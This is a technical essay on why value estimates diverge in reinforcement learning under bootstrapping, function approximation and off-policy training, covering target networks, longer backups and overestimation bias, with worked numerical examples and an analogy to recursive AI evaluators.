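Here b collects the rewards, and A is the average of x(S)[x(S) − γx(S′)], where x(S) denotes the features of state S. With one weight, A is a single number. A small enough step shrinks the error in w if A is positive, but every step enlarges it if A is negative. In the example, the features are 1 and 2. An update at state 1 contributes 1 × (1 − 1.98) = −0.98 to the average, and an update at state 2, when it loops, contributes 2 × (2 − 1.98) = 0.04, so A is positive only if state 2 receives more than about 96% of the updates.

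With many weights, A is a matrix, and the condition that guarantees stability is that A be positive definite. In words, whatever direction the weights are wrong in, the average update must have some component that points back. On-policy sampling ensures this, and the reason takes only a few lines. Ignore the rewards, which don't affect stability, and let V(S) be the estimate that the weights produce. The strength of the pull back toward zero is

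average of V(S)² − γ × average of V(S)V(S′)

The average of V(S)V(S′) can never exceed the larger of the averages of V(S)² and V(S′)². When an agent follows the policy for a long time, it enters each state as often as it leaves it, so these two averages are equal. The pull is then at least (1−γ) times the average of V(S)², which is positive. Under off-policy sampling, the two averages can differ. If training updates only state 1, V(S)² is w² while V(S′)² is 4w², and the 1% discount is far too small to offset this difference.

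Some problems satisfy the condition even off-policy. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that linear TD(0) converges with probability one on reversible chains, where in the long run the agent moves from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i. The proof requires the discount factor to be below a bound that depends on how much the off-policy chain differs from the on-policy one. The examples above are not reversible, since the agent never returns from state 2 to state 1.

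### Baird's counterexample

The two-state example has too few weights to represent arbitrary values, but estimates can also diverge in a more flexible model, as a counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 shows. Rawat describes it as a star of six states, in which the target policy (the one whose values the agent is learning) moves from any of the five outer states to the center state, while training samples all the states equally often.

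A common later version has six upper states and one lower state. The target policy always moves to the lower state and stays there, and all rewards are zero. Each state has its own weight, and all seven share an eighth. The estimate for an upper state is twice its own weight plus the shared weight. The estimate for the lower state is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. These eight weights can represent any values for the seven states, including the correct values, which are all zero.

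Every weight starts at 1 except the lower state's own weight, which starts at 10. We set γ = 0.99 and α = 1, and each sweep averages the updates for all seven states. The estimates then change as follows.

| Sweep | Each upper state | Lower state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 46.2 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 70.0 |

The upper states' targets lie above their estimates, so training raises their weights, including the shared one. The shared weight counts double in the lower state's estimate, so the targets rise too. The lower state's own update pulls down, but only by 1% of its estimate, and there is one such update for every six that push up. With three upper states instead of six, the same calculation gives estimates that rise at first and then return to zero. With six, the estimates diverge at any step size, even though the calculation contains no random noise. If training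 followed the target policy, nearly all updates would go to the lower state and the estimates would converge.

Fitting the targets completely at each round, instead of taking a small step toward them, would prevent divergence in Baird's example, because a model with enough weights then behaves like a table. The two-state example with the loop, a version of one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised, still diverges. Both states have a target of 1.98w, and the weight that fits the two targets best is 1.188w, so L in the recursion for accumulated error is 1.188. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error to 99% of its size, but the fitting step then enlarges it by more than the operator shrank it.

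### How often deep networks diverge

Deep Q-networks combine all three parts of the triad because they use Q-learning with a neural network and train on stored transitions from earlier versions of the policy. They still learned to play many Atari video games in the 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) examines when this combination fails by training variants of these networks on 57 Atari games. The study ran 336 combinations of settings three times each on every game and recorded the largest action value the network produced.

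"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" limited rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100 in size. It called any estimate beyond that limit "soft divergence". This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true values. But it can miss a lot of divergence, because the values an agent can realistically reach in these games are usually far below 100.

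No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning, where the network being trained also supplies the targets. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a two-state example where the estimates diverge if the model has only one weight. When they added a second weight, the estimates grew at first and then converged to zero.

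The settings had large effects. These are the rates of soft divergence for ordinary Q-learning, each averaged over all the other settings.

| Setting | More stable choice | Less stable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward in the target before bootstrapping | 10 steps: 21% | 1 step: 94% |
| Size of the network | Small: 53% | Larger: 67% |
| Choice of stored transitions for training | Uniform: 52% | Strongly favoring large TD errors: 77% |

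Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and so diverge less, but larger networks produced unrealistic values more often. The larger networks still played better, so a designer who wanted only to avoid unrealistic values would have chosen worse agents.

How the targets were computed also mattered. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. One variant reduced this overestimation by letting a delayed copy of the network choose the action while the current network scored it, and 33% of its runs diverged softly. In double Q-learning, the current network chooses and the delayed copy scores, and about 10% of runs diverged softly. Even with double Q-learning, favoring transitions with large TD errors raised the rate from 2% to 23%.

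Runs with unrealistic values usually played worse. A few Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the actions were still ranked roughly correctly. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames each, and the networks were small by current standards, so the percentages show which settings mattered in these experiments but shouldn't be used to predict a modern system's failure rate.

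### Methods that restore stability, and what they cost

Ordinary TD calculates how a change in the weights would move the estimate but treats the target as fixed, even though the target also changes. Baird's residual-gradient method accounts for both changes and reduces the squared Bellman error directly. In the two-state example, it multiplies w by about 0.90 at each update to state 1, so w shrinks. However, as Rawat notes, the method converges to a different solution.

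Minimizing the squared TD error can produce the wrong values, as a small example shows. An agent moves from state A to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B then always yields 1 and C always yields 0, so the true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0. With these values the squared TD error is ¼ on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of ⅛. If A's estimate stays at ½ but B's is ¾ and C's is ¼, the squared TD error is 1/16 on both steps, so the average is lower. A simple residual-gradient learner, which sees one sampled next state at a time, therefore learns the wrong values. To avoid the problem here, it would need two independent samples of the next state, which a simulator can provide but a robot can't, because it can't go back and repeat the step.

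Gradient-TD methods instead reduce the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. They need a second set of weights to estimate one of the averages in the calculation, which roughly doubles the computation and adds a second step size to tune. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the original gradient-TD method convergent but slow. It proves convergence for TDC(λ), a later gradient-TD method that also keeps a running average of recent features to spread each TD error over earlier states. Convergence can still be of limited use in practice. On the seven-state counterexample, a typical run of TDC quickly brings the error it minimizes close to zero, but the root mean square value error is still almost 2 after 1,000 steps.

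Emphatic TD weights each ordinary TD update so that the weighted data resemble on-policy data. In Hanna's formula for the on-policy case, the weight at each step is 1 (or another number, if some states matter more) plus γ times the previous weight, so states that the agent reaches after a long run of steps count for more. Off-policy, the method also multiplies the previous weight by the ratio of the target policy's probability of choosing the action to the agent's actual probability of choosing it. In the seven-state example, the target policy always moves to the lower state and the agent does so one time in seven, so the ratio is 7 when the agent makes that move and 0 otherwise. After three such moves in a row, which happens once in 343 attempts, the weight is about 389. The average update is right, but it depends on rare, very large weights.

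Another common remedy is regularization, which penalizes large weights. A penalty of strength η changes the pull A to A + η. In the two-state example, where A is −0.98, any η above 0.98 makes w shrink to its correct value of zero. This works only because the penalty pulls weights toward zero, which happens to be the right answer. *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) constructs a three-state chain with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and a linear model whose features can represent these values almost exactly. For some off-policy mixes of the three states, no penalty strength made TD's solution better than estimating zero for every state.

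A penalty can also create a failure. With one weight, the solution is b/(A+η). If A is −0.06, the solution is finite without a penalty, but the denominator is zero at η = 0.06. Similarly, in the three-state chain, when 90% of the updates went to one state and 5% to each of the others, the error had no upper limit near η = 0.0634. A larger η avoids that point but can push the weights so close to zero that the model is again no better than guessing zero. Manek and Kolter found a similar effect in small neural networks, where the error rose around η = 0.001 before it fell. They also found it in a method that learns emphatic weights by TD, which gave the right values without a penalty but could be arbitrarily wrong with one. They still consider regularization reasonable if it is tested over several orders of magnitude, and the best strength may change whenever the training data change.

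Some recent results give guarantees for Q-learning, where the target policy changes as the estimates do. Chen and Maguluri say its behavior with function approximation is not yet fully understood. They cite a linear variant that is provably stable if it computes targets from a delayed copy of the weights and clips estimates to an allowed range. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the target error, and some error remains because of the limits of the features. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, leave the algorithm unmodified and restrict only how the agent collects data. The agent usually favors actions with higher estimates and occasionally picks one at random. As the weights grow, it scales down the estimates it uses to choose actions, so large weights don't make its behavior more extreme.

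Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the weights falls at a known rate to a bounded level, which depends on the discount factor, the rewards, the features and the numbers of states and actions. Their theorem extends a 2024 proof by Sean Meyn that the weights stay bounded. It rules out unlimited growth but doesn't show that the weights settle at a single solution, let alone a good one. The same paper does prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values.

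### What carries over to recursive evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a theorem that extends the deadly triad to recursive reward modeling or amplification, so the comparison here is an analogy. Each part of the triad has a rough counterpart:

- **Shared parameters** resemble function approximation. If one language model judges both whole programs and their components, training it on programs also changes its verdicts on components.
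- **Self-generated targets**, as in amplification, resemble bootstrapping.
- **A mismatch between questions** resembles off-policy training. The loop may rely on the judge's answers to a certain kind of subquestion but rarely train or check the judge on that kind.

One important difference is that many judges give bounded scores. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that a program is secure, and its training target is its own answer to a subquestion, whether the login code is secure. In fact, neither is secure. As in the two-state example, the judge has a single weight, w, and its answers are 1/(1+e⁻ʷ) for the program and 1/(1+e⁻²ʷ) for the login code. Whenever w is above zero, the target is higher than the estimate, so training on the program question raises w.

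| w | Program is secure | Login code is secure (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

The scores can't exceed 1, so they saturate instead of growing without limit, which makes the failure harder to notice. A Q-network with estimates of a million is obviously broken, but this judge ends up giving a wrong answer a score near 1 while the gap between its estimate and its target shrinks toward zero, as it would in successful training. Van Hasselt and colleagues' check for impossible values would never detect this.

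Human labels on the subquestion correct this judge quickly. At w = 1, a label that the login code is insecure pulls w down about twelve times as hard as an update on the program question pushes it up. In this example, using such a label in roughly one update in twelve is therefore enough to offset the upward push. The figure would be different for a real judge, but a small share of labels on the questions that supply the targets can have a large effect.

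The analogy is weaker when each round trains a separate model. If agent Aₖ₋₁ stays fixed while it helps to evaluate Aₖ, updating Aₖ cannot change the targets for Aₖ during that round. Errors can still grow from one round to the next, as they did in the two-state example when fitting the targets completely in each round multiplied w by 1.188. Training all the agents jointly, as Leike and colleagues suggest, would bring back the immediate feedback if the agents shared parameters.

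Someone who runs a loop with shared parameters can test for this feedback without knowing any correct answers, by training the judge on a small batch of questions and comparing how far the targets moved with how far its scores on those questions moved. In the original two-state example, the target moves 1.98 times as far as the estimate, so every update widens the gap. The test has to be run early, because the bounded judge's ratio falls from close to 2 at w = 0.1 to about 0.1 at w = 3, when the judge already assigns a 95% probability to an insecure program being secure.

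## Choosing the training target: delayed copies and longer backups

In the two-state example, the estimates diverge because every update also raises the target. A designer can weaken this link by computing the target from an older copy of the model, which stays fixed while the model trains, or by including more real reward in the target, so that less of it comes from an estimate. A delayed copy mainly affects whether training is stable. Adding real reward also reduces the error carried into an estimate from later estimates.

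### What a delayed copy does

A target network is a second copy of an evaluator that serves only to compute targets. Deep Q-networks overwrite it with the current weights at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 updates. Other algorithms move it a small fraction τ of the way toward the current weights after each update:

copy ← copy + τ(current − copy)

With τ = 0.005, the copy needs about 140 updates to cover half of a sudden change in the model.

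Between updates to the copy, training is ordinary regression toward fixed targets. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, describe this as two nested loops. The inner loop fits the current targets, and each step of the outer loop makes a new copy, which completes one approximate application of the Bellman operator. If the values are stored in a table, the earlier bound applies directly, with γ as the multiplier and the inner loop's remaining error as ε.

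With function approximation, the fitting itself can enlarge errors, even with a delayed copy. Suppose training updates only state 1 of the two-state example, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 as before, and copies the weight after every m updates. Each period then multiplies w by 1.98 − 0.98 × 0.9ᵐ.

| Updates per copy | Growth per period | Growth after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.098 | 11,500-fold |
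| 10 | 1.64 | 139-fold |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2-fold |

The delay slows the divergence a great deal, but no interval stops it, because fitting the target completely still nearly doubles w. In a short training run, the divergence in the last row could easily look like stability.

A delayed copy can stop divergence when complete fitting is stable but small steps are not, as in Baird's counterexample. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) ran this counterexample 30 times per setting in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*. Their algorithms with a slowly updated copy converged, while the standard algorithms diverged even with a mild penalty on large weights.

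A delayed copy can also make training diverge when ordinary TD would converge. If the model in the two-state example estimates state 2 as −2w instead of 2w, ordinary TD multiplies w by 0.702 at each update, so it converges to the correct value of zero. A complete fit multiplies w by −1.98, so the estimates alternate in sign and grow. With a delayed copy, training converges if the copy is refreshed at least every ten updates and diverges if the interval is eleven or more.

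*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) generalizes this result. As the interval between target updates grows, Q-learning with a linear model approaches projected value iteration, which fits the targets completely in each round. If projected value iteration passes a stability test that covers every possible sequence of greedy policies, then Q-learning converges for all sufficiently long intervals, and also when the target is a sufficiently slow average. Ordinary Q-learning has its own version of the test, and passing one test doesn't imply passing the other. Even when both methods are stable, stability isn't guaranteed for the intervals between these two extremes.

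### Where training ends up

A delayed copy affects how training proceeds more than the solution it reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that if training converges, it still ends at the solution of the projected Bellman equation, where the estimates match their own targets as closely as the features allow. The copy doesn't bring this solution any closer to the true values.

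Zhang and colleagues change the solution by adding a penalty of strength η on large weights. Their proof for linear models also requires a limit on the size of the weights and a copy that changes much more slowly than the model. Freezing the target removes the term −γx(S)x(S′) from the matrix A of the previous section. The rest of the matrix always pulls the weights toward the best fit to the current target, so the model settles. The penalty then keeps that best fit from moving too far when the copy changes. In the original two-state example, η has to exceed 0.98, the same threshold as without a copy.

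The theorem covers both Q-learning and the evaluation of a fixed policy, and the policy that collects the data can differ by any amount from the one being learned. A large enough penalty can stabilize the evaluation of a fixed policy even without a delayed copy, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to make this work for Q-learning.

The final estimates can still be far off, as in Manek and Kolter's three-state chain. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-state example in which the value error had no upper limit when one state received about 71% of the updates and there was no penalty. A penalty of 0.01 left a spike in the error, while 0.02 and 0.03 kept it small. Zhang and colleagues did not establish when the penalty could be zero, but Lee does so for linear models that pass the stability test. For neural networks, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise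 Temporal Difference Methods*, prove convergence under regularity conditions if the designer tunes the update frequency well.

The best interval between copies also changes during training. Weissmann and colleagues trained agents on a grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short intervals, agents sometimes failed completely. With medium ones, they learned quickly but stopped improving, and with long ones, they learned slowly but succeeded. Early in training, the Bellman operator's contraction removes so much error that a rough fit is good enough. Near the solution, there is little error left to remove, so errors in the fit dominate. For Q-learning with a table, the researchers therefore derive a schedule that multiplies the interval by about γ^(−2/3) after each copy. At γ = 0.99, the interval doubles about every 103 copies. This schedule improves their bound on the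 number of samples by a logarithmic factor, and in the experiments it made training visibly steadier when the initial interval was short.

### The delayed copy in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification has the same moving target, since the model X learns from answers that people or programs build out of X's own replies. Christiano and colleagues therefore computed those answers with an average of X's weights over a horizon of 1,000 batches instead of the current X, and likened this to the target network in Q-learning. They wrote that early experiments suggested the averaging made training more stable, and that it did not materially slow learning.

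If the copy is an exponential average with a rate of 1/1,000, it reflects about 63% of a lasting change in X after 1,000 batches. An improvement on simple questions has to pass through the copy once for each level of harder questions that depend on them, so with five levels the lag is on the order of 5,000 batches. The same lag applies to new mistakes, so someone monitoring the loop has time to stop it before a mistake spreads far.

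The copy doesn't remove mistakes that are already in the answers. On a task that involved applying a permutation many times, Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy by the depth of recursion a question required. At a given depth, the combined system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X. X was less accurate than the combined system at the same depth, because it was trained to imitate that system. Averaging the weights can smooth out fluctuations between batches, but it can't correct a mistake that X makes consistently.

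### Using several real rewards before the estimate

The TD target in the first section contains one real reward. An n-step target contains n of them before it turns to an estimate:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the TD(0) target, and when n reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. If the rewards come from following the policy, the target inherits at most γⁿ times the largest value error, compared with γ times for TD(0). For γ = 0.99, raising n from 1 to 64 lowers this multiplier from 0.99 to 0.53.

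Longer targets are noisier. If every reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 64 undiscounted rewards has a standard deviation of 8. Averaging over many episodes reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when the rewards come from a different policy. If a stored trajectory contains a bad move at the fifth step that the policy being evaluated would never make, a ten-step target still counts its consequences against the first move. A one-step target avoids this by using the evaluator's estimate of what the policy would achieve from the next state.

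In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured how much the length of the chain matters. Their test problem, the combination lock, is a line of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained deep Q-networks on stored data with one-step and 64-step targets. The correct values were the same for both versions, and each could use whichever of two data sets suited it better.

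The one-step and 64-step versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with a network of the default size, so in this experiment the age of the copy mattered far less than the number of real rewards in the target.

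Park and colleagues found a similar pattern on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion stored transitions per environment. Standard methods often stopped improving well short of full success, even when the best of them used a network with 591 million parameters. On many of the tasks, n-step targets raised performance without changing the network size. On one task with many cubes to move, agents succeeded at all only when a high-level policy chose intermediate goals for a low-level one, because shortening the value function's chain was not enough. No method mastered all four tasks. The n-step methods also rely on short segments of the stored trajectories being nearly optimal, which is more plausible for the scripted data used here than it would be elsewhere.

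### The sum-of-residuals law

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive a formula that explains how small TD errors can go with large value errors. Consider a deterministic trajectory of H steps without discounting, and let Qₜ be the estimate at step t. The residual is the estimate minus its one-step target:

residualₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy the same equation with a residual of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

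residualₜ = (value error at t) − (value error at t+1)

Adding up these equations from t to the end cancels every value error except the one at t and the one at the end. The value at the end is known, so its error is zero, and

value error at t = sum of the residuals from t to the end

This identity holds at any point in training, and the drive home was an example of it. In the following example, each step has a penalty of 1 and the agent is four steps from the end.

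| Steps left | True value | Estimate | Residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | −3.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No residual is larger than 0.3, but the first estimate is off by 0.8. How the sum grows on longer trajectories depends on whether the residuals cancel. Suppose their typical size is 0.1. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error at the start of an H-step trajectory is 0.1 × √H, or 2.3 for 512 steps and 6.4 for 4,096. If they all have the same sign, the error is 51 for 512 steps and 410 for 4,096. Xu and colleagues give an example in which every residual is positive because the rewards are all negative and the network's estimates are shrunk toward zero.

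A discount limits the sum because it multiplies each residual by γ once for every step into the future. At γ = 0.995, independent residuals of 0.1 produce a typical error of at most about 1, however long the trajectory is. Residuals of the same sign can still produce an error of 20, the bound ε/(1−γ) from earlier.

For n-step targets, Xu and colleagues divide the trajectory into H/n blocks. There are fewer residuals to add up, but each target now includes the cost of the stored actions inside its block. If each of these actions is on average c worse than what the policy would have done, then

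(typical error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × c²

The TD loss is the average squared residual. The first term relies on the assumption that the residuals are roughly independent. The second term grows with the square of H because the costs all have the same sign. The table shows the typical error for H = 1,000, assuming a TD loss of 0.01 for every n.

| Steps per target, n | If c = 0.001 | If c = 0.01 |
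|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Longer targets cut the error by two thirds when the data is nearly optimal, but triple it when each action loses ten times as much reward. Most data sets contain both good and bad stretches, so no single n is right for every stretch.

### Extending only some of the targets

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) therefore decides at each stored action whether to extend the target through it. The critic, the model that estimates action values, scores the stored action and N actions sampled from a model of the policy that collected the data. If the stored action scores at least as high as the best sample, the target continues for another step. Otherwise it stops there and uses an estimate.

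Xu and colleagues tested this on a combination lock with some wrong actions mixed into the data. On clean data, the error of one-step TD rose by three orders of magnitude between 512 and 4,096 states, far more than the factor of 3 expected for independent residuals or 8 for residuals of the same sign. The sum-of-residuals law still holds, so the residuals must have been much larger on the longer lock.

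The 64-step version avoided this growth but failed whenever the data contained wrong actions, even when 88% of the segments had none. Near the end of the longest lock, one wrong action sets the agent back about 4,000 steps, so a few of them can ruin many targets. HQL had the lowest error at every length.

On 30 simulated robot tasks, where every method had the same number of targets per update, HQL's average success rate was 74%, against 49% for the best ordinary TD method, which used eight-step targets. HQL without the gate did worst of all. On eight even longer manipulation tasks, a version of HQL reached 82%, while fixed targets of 100 and 200 steps reached 53% and 46%. Those eight comparisons used only one training run per method.

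HQL rarely built long targets. In a sample of its training, 77% of targets used a single step, 17% used two, and none used more than six of the sixteen available. Xu and colleagues conclude that which targets HQL extends matters more than how far it extends them. However, a stored action that is no better or worse than the four samples it is compared with would pass the test 20% of the time by chance, which is close to the observed rate. A comparison with a gate that opens at random equally often would show how much the selection contributes.

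### Chunks and halves

Action chunking shortens the chain of estimates without adding bias from stored actions the policy might not choose. In a method called Q-chunking, the critic scores a block of actions together. With blocks of eight, a trajectory of 1,000 steps needs only 125 estimates. The stored actions don't bias the score because the critic takes them as input and is meant to score their results.

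The disadvantage is that the agent has to choose eight actions together and carry them out without reacting to what happens. For each chunk, it must choose 40 numbers to move a robot arm with five controls, or 168 to move a humanoid with 21. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Q-chunking succeeded every time on two of the arm tasks and never on the two humanoid mazes. Its average success rate was 45%, and adding HQL's gate between chunks raised it to 81%.

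Park and colleagues call for a simple method that extends beyond two levels to horizons of any length. *Transitive RL* (2025) attempts this for tasks where an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It estimates the distance between two states by choosing a state in between and adding the distances of the two halves. In principle, each round doubles the path length it can estimate, so a path of 4,096 steps takes 12 rounds.

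Shortening the chain this way helps a great deal when fitting errors are proportional to the value, but hardly at all when they are a fixed size. Suppose the distance of a single step is known exactly, and every later fit adds 0.1 to the estimate. One-step TD makes 4,096 fits along the path, for a total error of 410. Doubling makes 4,095 fits in a tree, and their errors add up to about the same total. If each fit instead shrinks the estimate by 1%, the one-step TD estimate never gets above 99, however long the path is. Doubling shrinks the total only 12 times, which gives about 3,630, an error of 11%.

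### Value models for long chains of thought

Long chains also occur in language models that reason at length before answering. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training them, uses a value model to predict after each token how well the answer will turn out. The only real reward often comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. PPO's targets usually average n-step returns of every length, and a number λ controls how quickly their weights fall as n grows. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places from the end. At 1,000 places, the weight is effectively zero, so the value model learns almost entirely from its own later estimates.

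In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identify this decay of the reward signal as one cause of PPO's failure on long chains of thought. They instead trained the value model on full returns (λ = 1). Because the current model generates the answers, full returns don't introduce the bias that stored data would. But they are noisy. If a mostly sound argument ends in an arithmetic slip, every token in it gets the target for a wrong answer.

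### Longer backups for a recursive evaluator

Amplification normally makes the shortest possible backup, since Christiano and colleagues perform only one step of decomposition per iteration. A designer could lengthen it by having the person, or the model of that person, split each subquestion again before calling X. In the earlier branching calculation, with three subanswers per question and a 1% error rate at every step, a level 3 answer was wrong 33% of the time. If X answers only the 27 simplest questions and the intermediate answers go directly into the next level, at most 28 steps with a 1% error rate remain, which are those 27 answers and the training of X on the result. The level 3 answer is then wrong about 24.5% of the time, even if the intermediate steps introduce no errors.

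Checking the simplest answers would help more. If all 27 were certain to be right, the rate would fall to 12%, even with a training step at every level. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program that split the questions similarly received correct answers to basic factual ones.

A later real outcome is a different sort of anchor, and it can test the verdict as a whole. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that a program will go a year without a security breach, and it gives every program 95%. But 10% of the programs not yet breached suffer a breach each quarter, so only 66% last the year. Outcomes can inform the training target before the year ends. After three months, the target for a breached program is 0, and the target for the others is the judge's new estimate for the rest of the year. If that estimate is 97%, the average target is 0.9 × 97%, or 87%. Each additional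 quarter replaces more of the judge's estimate with observed outcomes, so the average target falls to 79% after six months and to the true 66% after the full year.

For a transit system the wait would be ten years, and by then the judge may be evaluating very different designs. Later outcomes can also be biased in the same way as long off-policy targets. If a badly managed city builds a good design, the poor result partly reflects decisions that the judge's verdict didn't cover. If owners fix a program after the audit, its later safety record reflects the fixed version. If the judge rejects a design, nobody builds it, so there is no outcome to show that the rejection was a mistake.

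A designer could borrow HQL's gate and use an outcome only when the decisions after the verdict were reasonable. But HQL's critic decides this for its own targets, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation. In a recursive scheme, a judge in that position could reject outcomes that contradict its verdict by attributing them to the later decisions, so someone else would have to decide which outcomes to use.

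## Covering the inputs the evaluator will be asked about

A delayed copy changes how old the estimate in a target is, and a longer backup changes how much of the target comes from that estimate. With either method, the estimate still has to be right for the input used in the target. That input may be a robot movement nobody has tried or a subquestion that never came up in training, and a low error on the training data is weak evidence that the estimate is right for such inputs. An agent that picks whatever scores highest makes this worse because it tends to pick inputs whose scores are too high.

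### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.54 and is above 0 in all but one case in 1,024. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its targets, so errors that average to zero still push the targets up, an effect called maximization bias.

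The bias grows because the inflated targets become the next round's estimates. Suppose every state has ten such actions, all rewards are 0, and each round of training leaves fresh noise of the same size in the estimates. If the estimates are too high by b on average, the next targets are too high by γ(b + 1.54). At γ = 0.9, the bias is 1.4 after one round, 2.6 after two and 3.8 after three, and it levels off at 13.8. This is the earlier recursion with L = γ and a per-step error of 1.54γ. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum, so the noise would average out and the bias would stay at 0.

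| Actions to choose from | Average highest estimate | Long-run bias, γ = 0.9 | Long-run bias, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.1 | 56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.8 | 152 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 22.6 | 248 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 29.2 | 321 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of actions and in proportion to the noise. If one action is much better than the rest, the bias almost disappears, because the agent picks that action whatever the noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that overestimates on Atari games were more common and more severe than people had recognized.

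Many robot tasks have a continuous range of actions, so an agent can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network, the actor, to raise the score it gets from a value model, the critic. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that under basic assumptions this training also leads to overestimates. They then tested DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking tasks. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly too high compared with the returns from 1,000 episodes.

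In another experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the search from the bootstrapping. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged whether the target network copied the critic at once or followed it slowly. When the policy was also learning from the critic, fast copying made the estimates diverge. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor moves toward that action, and the critic then has to evaluate a worse policy.

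### Scoring the choice with a second estimate

The bias arises because the same noise that gets an action chosen also inflates its score. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, the second set has no tendency to overrate the actions that the first overrates.

This can make the target too low. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, noise of size 1 makes the first set choose the worse action 24% of the time. The second set's score for that action is 0 on average, so the average target is 0.76, below the best action's value of 1. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger go further and use the smaller of two critics' scores for the chosen action. The table gives the average error of each rule, before discounting, when the two sets of estimates have independent errors of size 1.

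| Score used in the target | Ten actions, all worth 0 | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one set | +1.54 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Second set's score for the first set's choice | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two scores for that choice | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.56 |

They argue that underestimates are acceptable because an agent avoids actions with low scores, so the policy doesn't spread those errors the way it spreads overestimates. But the low scores still enter the targets for earlier states. In the last column, an error of −0.56 at every step would add up to −56 at γ = 0.99. Real critics train on much of the same data, so they share some of their errors and the minimum is less extreme.

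A second estimate also helps less when it shares errors with the first. If the two sets' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the 1.54 overestimate returns. This explains a disappointing result for double DQN in an actor-critic method. Double DQN uses the delayed copy as its second estimate, and because the policy changed slowly, the copy was too similar to the current network to help much.

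Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger built an algorithm called TD3 that combines the smaller-of-two rule with less frequent policy updates and slightly randomized target actions. They then tested versions that removed or replaced the rule and kept the rest. These are average returns at the end of training, over ten runs each.

| Scoring rule | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
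| Smaller of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning | 9,433 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

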